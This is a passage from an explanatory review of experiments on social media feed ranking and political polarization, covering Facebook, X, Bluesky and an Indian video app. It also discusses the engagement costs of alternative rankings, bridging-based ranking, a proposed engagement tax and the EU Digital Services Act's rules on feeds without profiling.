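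None of the three experiments detected a change in affective polarization. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the researchers also measured seven other outcomes, including how extreme people's ideology was and whether they believed false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight outcomes. None of 272 additional tests on subgroups showed a significant effect.

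Guess said there was limited evidence that his two experiments affected political attitudes or behaviour away from the platforms (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A related experiment, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, reduced posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%. It found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen many such posts before.

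### The emergency changes after the election

The comparison feed departed from Facebook's normal ranking during part of these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The article on the chronological feed did not report these changes. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

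This matters most for the finding that the chronological feed had 69% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed. Suppose the emergency changes cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. Without those changes, untrustworthy content would have made up about 3.4% of the ranked feed instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed, at 4.4%, would then have had only about 28% more.

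The correction could be smaller, because about 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before the election. It could also be larger, because election misinformation may have surged in November and hidden part of the reduction. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted accounts that Facebook had repeatedly caught posting misinformation.

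Guess and his co-authors had already acknowledged in their article that comparing against another ranking might have produced different results. That caveat answers part of the objection, but readers could not have learned from it that the comparison had changed midway. *Science*, which published the article, added an editorial to draw attention to the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

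The dispute is mainly about exposure, but it also limits what the experiment can show about attitudes. If the ranked feed was calmer than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed may have understated the effect of Facebook's normal ranking. The experiment on like-minded sources is less vulnerable to this problem because both of its groups had ranked feeds with Meta's emergency changes.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

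Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks. About three quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

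The table shows the change compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

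All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off is. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), while switching off moved them by only 0.02. The group that could switch off was about three times as large (3,759 people compared with 1,206), so a small sample probably doesn't explain why switching off had no significant effect.

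Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the accounts people followed. People who switched to the ranked feed saw more conservative posts and began to follow more conservative activists. At the end of the experiment, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If they switched the algorithm off, they would still see much of the content they had first found through it. Participants who had used the ranked feed before the experiment may already have followed such accounts, which would explain why switching it off had so little effect.

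This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The analysis of feed content relies on a small group who ran a browser extension. People who choose the chronological feed, which isn't the default, may also react to ranking differently from other users. They were older and better educated than other participants, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for these traits, but could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

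Switching the algorithm on made people more conservative rather than more extreme in both directions. It had no significant effect on affective polarization or on which party they supported. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. If that difference is real, Republicans and Democrats moved further apart on policy without disliking each other more. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

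### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm changes many features of a feed at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied exposure to one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They ran the experiment in July and August 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and *Science* published it in 2025. A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence, distrust of others and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

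The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own treatment and control groups, and 1,256 participants completed the study. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down the feeds of one treatment group and added hostile posts to the feeds of the other. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the recipient's politics.

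| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these two-point changes on a 100-point scale with about three years of the long-term rise in US affective polarization, a comparison that makes them sound larger. Both intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments found effects in opposite directions, as expected, which is reassuring. Short surveys in the feed gave similar results for warmth and also recorded changes in anger and sadness. The changes in emotion were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment, and the researchers did not test whether the changes in warmth lasted.

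The effects on warmth are about the same size, although one group's exposure changed much more than the other's. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. One group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day, and the other saw about four more. Adding hostile posts might have a stronger effect than removing them, especially if the added posts match the reader's politics. The intervals are wide, though, so the similarity could also be due to chance.

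*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) reports an earlier experiment that used a fixed set of posts instead of people's own feeds. People felt less animosity towards the other party after seeing a feed that moved anti-democratic posts down than after seeing one ranked by engagement. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.20 when the researchers replaced the posts. Putting warnings on the posts backfired among conservatives. These effects may be larger than those of a similar change in everyday use, because people saw the feed only once, in a study.

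### None of the field experiments changed only the points for a comment

All these experiments are relevant to engagement ranking, but none of the field experiments isolated the engagement weight η:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What they left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, 2020 | The whole ranking | Friends, Pages and groups |
| No reshares, 2020 | Removed one kind of post | Points for comments and reactions |
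| Fewer like-minded sources, 2020 | Moved down posts from one's own side | Points for all signals |
| X's algorithm, 2023 | The whole ranking and posts from accounts not followed | Accounts followed at the start |
| Hostile posts, 2024 | Moved or added posts because of their content | X's ranking of other posts |

Setting η = 0 removes the points for comments, but clicks still determine the order and the platform can still demote misinformation. A chronological feed also removes the click ranking and the demotion. Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy posts than its ranked feed, but lowering the comment weight might not have the same result. Similarly, the chronological feed's lack of effect on attitudes doesn't show what would happen if a comment were worth five points instead of 30.

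Reducing posts from like-minded sources is closer to reducing personalisation, λ, than to reducing η, but differs from both. A lower λ gives the other side's behaviour more influence over a user's ranking, whereas the experiment moved posts down because of the source's political leaning, regardless of who had clicked on them.

The ranking experiments by Germano, Gómez and their colleagues set η to 0 or 100, but they changed λ at the same time and measured clicks rather than opinions. Facebook's internal tests of individual weights came closer to isolating η, but the published results cover misinformation and activity, not political attitudes.

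The results of Piccardi and colleagues can suggest how η might affect feelings about the other party. They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. A higher η might therefore show people more hostile posts mainly by showing them more politics. About 32% of the posts their participants saw were political, and a third of those were hostile. If a higher η raised the political share to 40% and a third of political posts were still hostile, people would see about 25% more hostile posts. That is close to the increase that lowered warmth toward the other party by 2.5 degrees. However, no experiment has tested whether a higher η would raise the political share this much.

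### Why Facebook and X gave different results

The Facebook experiments lasted three months and found no effect on affective polarization, while seven days of altered feeds on X changed it, so the length of the experiments alone can't explain the difference. In the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, researchers surveyed participants in November and December, while their feeds were still altered, so an effect could not have faded because the treatment had ended.

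The amount of hostile content that the researchers removed is a better explanation. For every hundred posts, the experiments cut the following number of uncivil or hostile ones:

| Experiment | Fewer uncivil or hostile posts per hundred |
|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook | 0.3 |
| Chronological feed, Facebook | 1.4 |
| Hostile posts moved down, X | about 10 |

The last definition is broader, but the X experiment still clearly changed the feed far more in this respect. It also included only people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political. On Facebook, political posts made up 13.5% of participants' feeds, so demoting 51 posts a day from the participant's own side probably removed only about seven political ones.

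This could also explain why experiments that change how many posts people see from each political side give inconsistent results. Piccardi and colleagues note that among earlier trials that showed people more posts from the other party, one found less polarization and another found more. A calm argument and an insult from the other side both count as exposure to opposing views, but they probably affect readers differently.

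X's algorithm made people more conservative, possibly because it gave conservative posts more of an advantage than liberal ones. Hostility does not explain the shift. Facebook's chronological feed reduced posts from both sides in almost the same proportion, so users had little reason to move in either direction. The choice of questions may also matter, because Gauthier and colleagues asked about recent events, such as the investigations of Donald Trump, and opinions on these may be easier to change than party loyalty.

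The studies look more contradictory than they are because they differ in statistical power. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, a change of two degrees is 0.1 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out effects larger than roughly that size, but an effect half that size could exist on both platforms. The X studies are much smaller, and small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

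Past use of the platforms could also hide an effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that removing something does not reveal the effect of having added it. In their comparison, long-time users of a language app who were asked to stop for a week would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Most Facebook participants had spent years with a ranked feed, and the experiments could not undo that. The effect of reducing like-minded sources did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook, which counts slightly against this explanation, although few participants may have been new enough for a difference to show.

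Experiments in which people stop using a platform give some idea of how large an effect to expect. In the largest, randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, affective polarization fell slightly, but not significantly after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. If leaving the platform has such a small short-term effect, changing the points for comments will probably have an even smaller one, at least when the change applies to only a few users.

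### When everyone's feed changes

In an experiment that changes the feed for individual users, all participants see posts from politicians, publishers and friends who mostly respond to the ordinary ranking. Moving one participant to a chronological feed doesn't change what a party decides to post. That participant's friends still find posts through the ranked feed and may pass them on.

An experiment could miss much of the effect of engagement ranking if the ranking also changes what publishers write. Suppose that 10 of every 100 posts they write would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement. Because the ranking favors hostile posts, publishers write 20, and the ranking then raises the number users see to 25. An experiment that switches some users to a chronological feed would find a difference of five, because those users would still see 20. If the platform switched off engagement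 ranking for everyone and publishers went back to writing 10, users would see 15 fewer hostile posts per 100.

Accounts from political parties in Poland and elsewhere after 2018 suggest that publishers and politicians adapt in this way, though Polish parties' posts changed less uniformly than those accounts implied. Friends could adapt too. If fewer people in a group comment angrily, others may also do so less, and everyone's opinion of the other side could improve a little. Such effects develop over months or years and reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the two won't reveal them.

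Bak-Coleman and colleagues therefore also value evidence from whole populations, such as studies that use the gradual spread of internet access or social media. Those studies fairly consistently link social media to polarization, lower trust and support for populists. But they compare levels of access rather than rankings, so they can't show whether a high weight on comments is responsible.

Platform-wide effects are possible, but they may be small or harmless. If the feed became calmer, users might look for arguments elsewhere, and publishers might find other ways to provoke them. An experiment that finds no effect on individuals is still evidence against the idea that a few months of a more partisan feed make each reader noticeably more partisan.

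Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend recruiting connected parts of a network instead of isolated individuals. A platform could, for example, lower the comment weight for everyone in some towns and leave it unchanged in others, then survey people in both. Friends, local newspapers and local politicians in the towns with the lower weight would have reason to adapt together. National parties and large publishers would still write mainly for users with the old weight, so even this experiment would probably miss part of the effect.

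## What other rankings cost in engagement

If comments, shares and reactions keep people active and also lift extreme posts, a platform that gives them less weight should expect to lose some activity. The size of the loss matters to companies that earn money from ads in the feed. In experiments with other feeds, the loss has ranged from nothing measurable to about a third of the time people spend.

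### Three feeds on Bluesky

William Brady and ten co-authors built their own feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply the ranking, and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to the accounts that post most. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

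The engagement feed showed more toxic political posts than the chronological one. Moral outrage and political content increased the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage. The diversified feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed in both periods.

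People with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more than people with the other feeds. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more. But the study was a weak test of what a platform would lose by changing its ranking. Hardly anyone engaged with divisive posts under any ranking, so a change among the few very active users would have been hard to detect. Neither account of the study gives figures for time spent.

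Participants with the engagement feed also came to believe that people in their network disliked the other party more. This belief about other people can change without any change in affective polarization.

Northwestern University's two accounts of the diversified feed disagree about how it worked. Kellogg Insight describes a feed that only reduced the influence of extreme users and made no decisions about content. If so, the fall in toxicity supports the idea that a few very active people distort what everyone sees. The university's press release adds that the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If that is right, part of the fall came directly from the feed's design.

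### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that hiding toxic content reduced engagement. They recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and for six weeks a browser extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from a randomly chosen group. The extension hid anything that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed 7% of what the group would have seen and cut the average toxicity score by 73%.

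| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −9.2% (1.3 minutes a day) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites, mainly social media | +22% (1.8 minutes a day) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Facebook | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Twitter | −25% |

Users moved some of the lost time to competitors such as Reddit, so a company that hides toxic posts on its own may lose more engagement than it would under an industry-wide rule. The change in what users wrote suggests that the benefit would grow, because their friends would see fewer toxic posts too.

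Hiding posts might reduce use simply because it leaves less to read. To check this, the researchers showed posts to 4,120 people in a separate survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. There were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again, but not to read posts that were merely profane. People may therefore spend more time on a feed even though they like it less.

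Hiding toxic posts can harm users, however. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues' *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), a similar extension worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations among 664 users. Hiding random non-toxic posts had no such effect. Hiding toxic posts also increased loneliness, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The researchers suggest that users learn what people around them care about even from hostile exchanges. The finding applies to hiding posts completely, whereas a lower comment weight would only move them down the feed.

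### Random posts in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested a much more drastic change. An Indian video platform similar to TikTok, with about 200 million users, replaced its personalised ranking with randomly selected posts for 2 million users, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. In this study, "toxic" mainly means posts attacking minorities, especially Muslims.

Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. Much of the drop in toxic posts follows from lower use. Users with the usual feed saw an average of 247 posts, 19 of them toxic, while those with the random feed saw 212, about 14 of them toxic. The toxic share fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5%. The abstract of a later version, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), attributes the drop in exposure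 mainly to lower use by people with a strong interest in toxic posts.

Random selection also cut exposure to toxic content by 49% among users who had seen the most of it before, but those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, because their old feed had protected them from such posts.

Users partly compensated for the change. They became 18% more likely to share a toxic post they saw, so the number of toxic posts they shared fell by only 20%. The users most drawn to such posts sought them out, and in a survey they reported spending more time on other apps. Political attitudes did not differ between the two groups, and Kalra could rule out a difference of five percentage points.

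The 35% loss in engagement under random selection is a poor estimate of how much engagement would fall with a lower engagement weight (η). Random selection ignores all the platform's data about a user, including an interest in cookery or cricket, whereas a lower η would not.

### Two weeks, three months, two years

Companies usually decide whether to launch a ranking change after one or two weeks of testing, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Their paper draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and on leaked and published tests. Several of those tests would have led to a different decision if they had ended earlier:

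| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook made the feed mostly chronological (2018) | Time spent fell 3% in ten days | Still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking | Posts viewed rose about 0.4% in a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |

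Long-run engagement depends on retention, meaning whether people come back to the platform. Sensational posts can increase short-run engagement, which is what people do with the posts in front of them, but lower retention. In that case, a two-week test would overstate how much engagement a platform loses by ranking for quality.

With the chronological feed, by contrast, the loss of engagement grew over time. In the 2020 election experiments, the chronological feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 viewed about 38% fewer posts a day. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that engagement rose when people switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one. Ranking keeps people on a platform, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving points for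 comments.

Workshop participants generally thought that active signals predict retention better than passive ones, and long comments better than short ones. If they are right, a company has a long-run reason to keep η high. But they also agreed that the best weights for retention are very hard to estimate. Facebook's experience does not clearly support a high η, since it removed the weight on "angry" reactions without any loss of activity.

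### Approval from both sides

A platform could also keep counting active signals but give more credit to posts that people on both political sides approve of. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) discusses this approach, called bridging. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes to correct misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The software fits this model to the ratings:

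predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ (mu) | The average tendency to rate notes as helpful |
| i(u) | How generous rater u is |
| i(n) | How helpful note n is after allowing for raters' viewpoints |
| f(u), f(n) | The positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the software infers from past ratings |

When a rater and a note are on the same side, f(u) × f(n) is positive and the model predicts a good rating. Approval from a note's own side therefore adds little to i(n), the number X uses to decide whether to show the note. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that an ordinary recommender instead uses this product to find the items closest to each user.

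Suppose that left-leaning raters are at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1, that μ + i(u) is 0.2 for everyone, and that nine in ten raters lean left:

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Average of all ratings | i(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

Note A has the higher average, but it no longer benefits from the left's larger numbers, and only note B passes the publication threshold of 0.40.

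*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examined what happened after this model replaced majority voting in February 2022. Raters split less neatly into two camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes also received a verdict. Other changes at the time may have contributed to these results, and the study looked at notes rather than a feed. A feed that used bridging might similarly have little political content to promote on the most divisive subjects.

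A post that the left likes and the right attacks in the comments draws engagement from both sides. If the software treated comments as approval, bridging would promote such posts, which it is supposed to demote.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of bridging in real feeds. It randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 election. One alternative, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. This feed had no significant effect on affective polarization or on time spent on Facebook and Reddit, but reduced time on X.

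Two of the other rankings significantly reduced affective polarization, each by about 0.04 standard deviations. One added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. The other ranked compassionate or well-reasoned posts higher and insults and outrage lower. It scored posts on their text rather than on who approved of them, although the researchers also call compassionate or well-reasoned text "bridging".

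Across all five alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why. The gain on X shows that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise even the time people spend there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extension could not change feeds on phones, so the benefits and drawbacks might be larger if a platform made the change itself.

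### Adding survey answers and quality ratings

Platforms can also leave the points for comments alone and add other terms to the score:

score = p(click) + η × p(comment) + s × p(worth it) + q × quality

Here p(worth it) is the predicted chance that the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time. Quality is a rating of the post itself by trained raters or a classifier, and s and q are weights. In the earlier example of two posts about a town council, the budget explainer scored 0.60 and the attack on the majority scored 1.10 at η = 30. Suppose that 60% of users would call the explainer worth their time and 30% would say the same of the attack. With s = 2 and q = 0, the scores become 1.80 and 1.70, so the explainer ranks first. It does so whenever s exceeds about 1.7, even though a comment still adds 30 points.

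Surveys can also reach users who never comment, because a platform can ask a random sample. The answers are scarce, though, so software has to predict most of them. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Surveys also don't guarantee political balance, since a feed built from Twitter users' stated wishes was less hostile but more one-sided.

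Companies report that adding survey-based scores to a ranking can increase engagement. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey that asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding predicted answers to a platform's ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports similar gains for short videos. Neither result concerns political extremity, and a company has little reason to publicise a survey score that reduced its traffic.

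### A tax on likes and shares

If a lower η does cost a platform money, it may not choose one voluntarily. Germano and colleagues therefore propose an "engagement tax", a charge τ (tau) for every like or share on the platform. The platform's profit becomes

profit = ENG(η) − τ × H(η)

where ENG is clicks plus likes and shares, and H is likes and shares alone. The reasoning is the same as for a tax on pollution. When η is above zero, one user's like changes what others see, and the platform does not pay for any harm this causes. Regulators can count likes without having to judge which posts are true.

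Germano and colleagues conclude that the platform's preferred η falls as the tax rises. In their model, however, the response would be a sudden jump, because a higher η adds only likes and shares, each worth one unit to the platform. Suppose that raising η from 0 to 100 increases likes and shares from 30 to 40 per hundred clicks:

| | Profit at η = 0 | Profit at η = 100 | Platform prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
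| No tax | 130 | 140 | η = 100 |
| τ = 0.5 | 115 | 120 | η = 100 |
| τ = 1.5 | 85 | 80 | η = 0 |

A tax below the value of a like raises revenue but doesn't change the ranking. If the tax is above that value, the platform loses money on every like and would do best to discourage likes altogether. The response might be more gradual on a real platform, where likes also bring people back. But a regulator would need a good estimate of what a like is worth, which the companies know much better than anyone else.

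The case for the tax also depends on U-shaped participation, without which a tax that lowered η would increase polarization. Germano and colleagues accept that entertainment needs no such tax and suggest limiting it to subjects such as politics and health. Someone would then have to decide which posts are political, and those decisions would be open to dispute, though easier than deciding which posts are false.

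A platform could avoid the tax by relying on untaxed signals. If only likes and shares were taxed, the platform could give more weight to comments, which come disproportionately from the political extremes, so the tax could make the feed more polarizing. Germano and colleagues suggest higher rates for the signals with the most pronounced U shape, which would close this loophole, but a platform could still turn to time spent on a post.

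They also warn that a platform might make up for a lower η with more personalisation (a higher λ), and that regulators may need to control both. This wouldn't work in their basic model, where personalisation raises engagement only through more likes and shares, which the tax also covers. But it could work if personalisation makes people stay longer or click more, as Kalra's experiment suggests it does, because the tax wouldn't cover that gain.

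### Feeds without profiling in the EU

EU law regulates personalisation, not the weight given to engagement. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. Article 27 also requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions.

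A platform could comply by offering a chronological feed of followed accounts. A single list for everyone, ranked by total comments and shares, would also seem to meet the requirement. In the model of Germano and colleagues, that list is a feed with λ = 0 and any η the platform chooses, so it could still promote extreme posts. The law also lets platforms keep the profiled feed for everyone who does not switch, and Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls.
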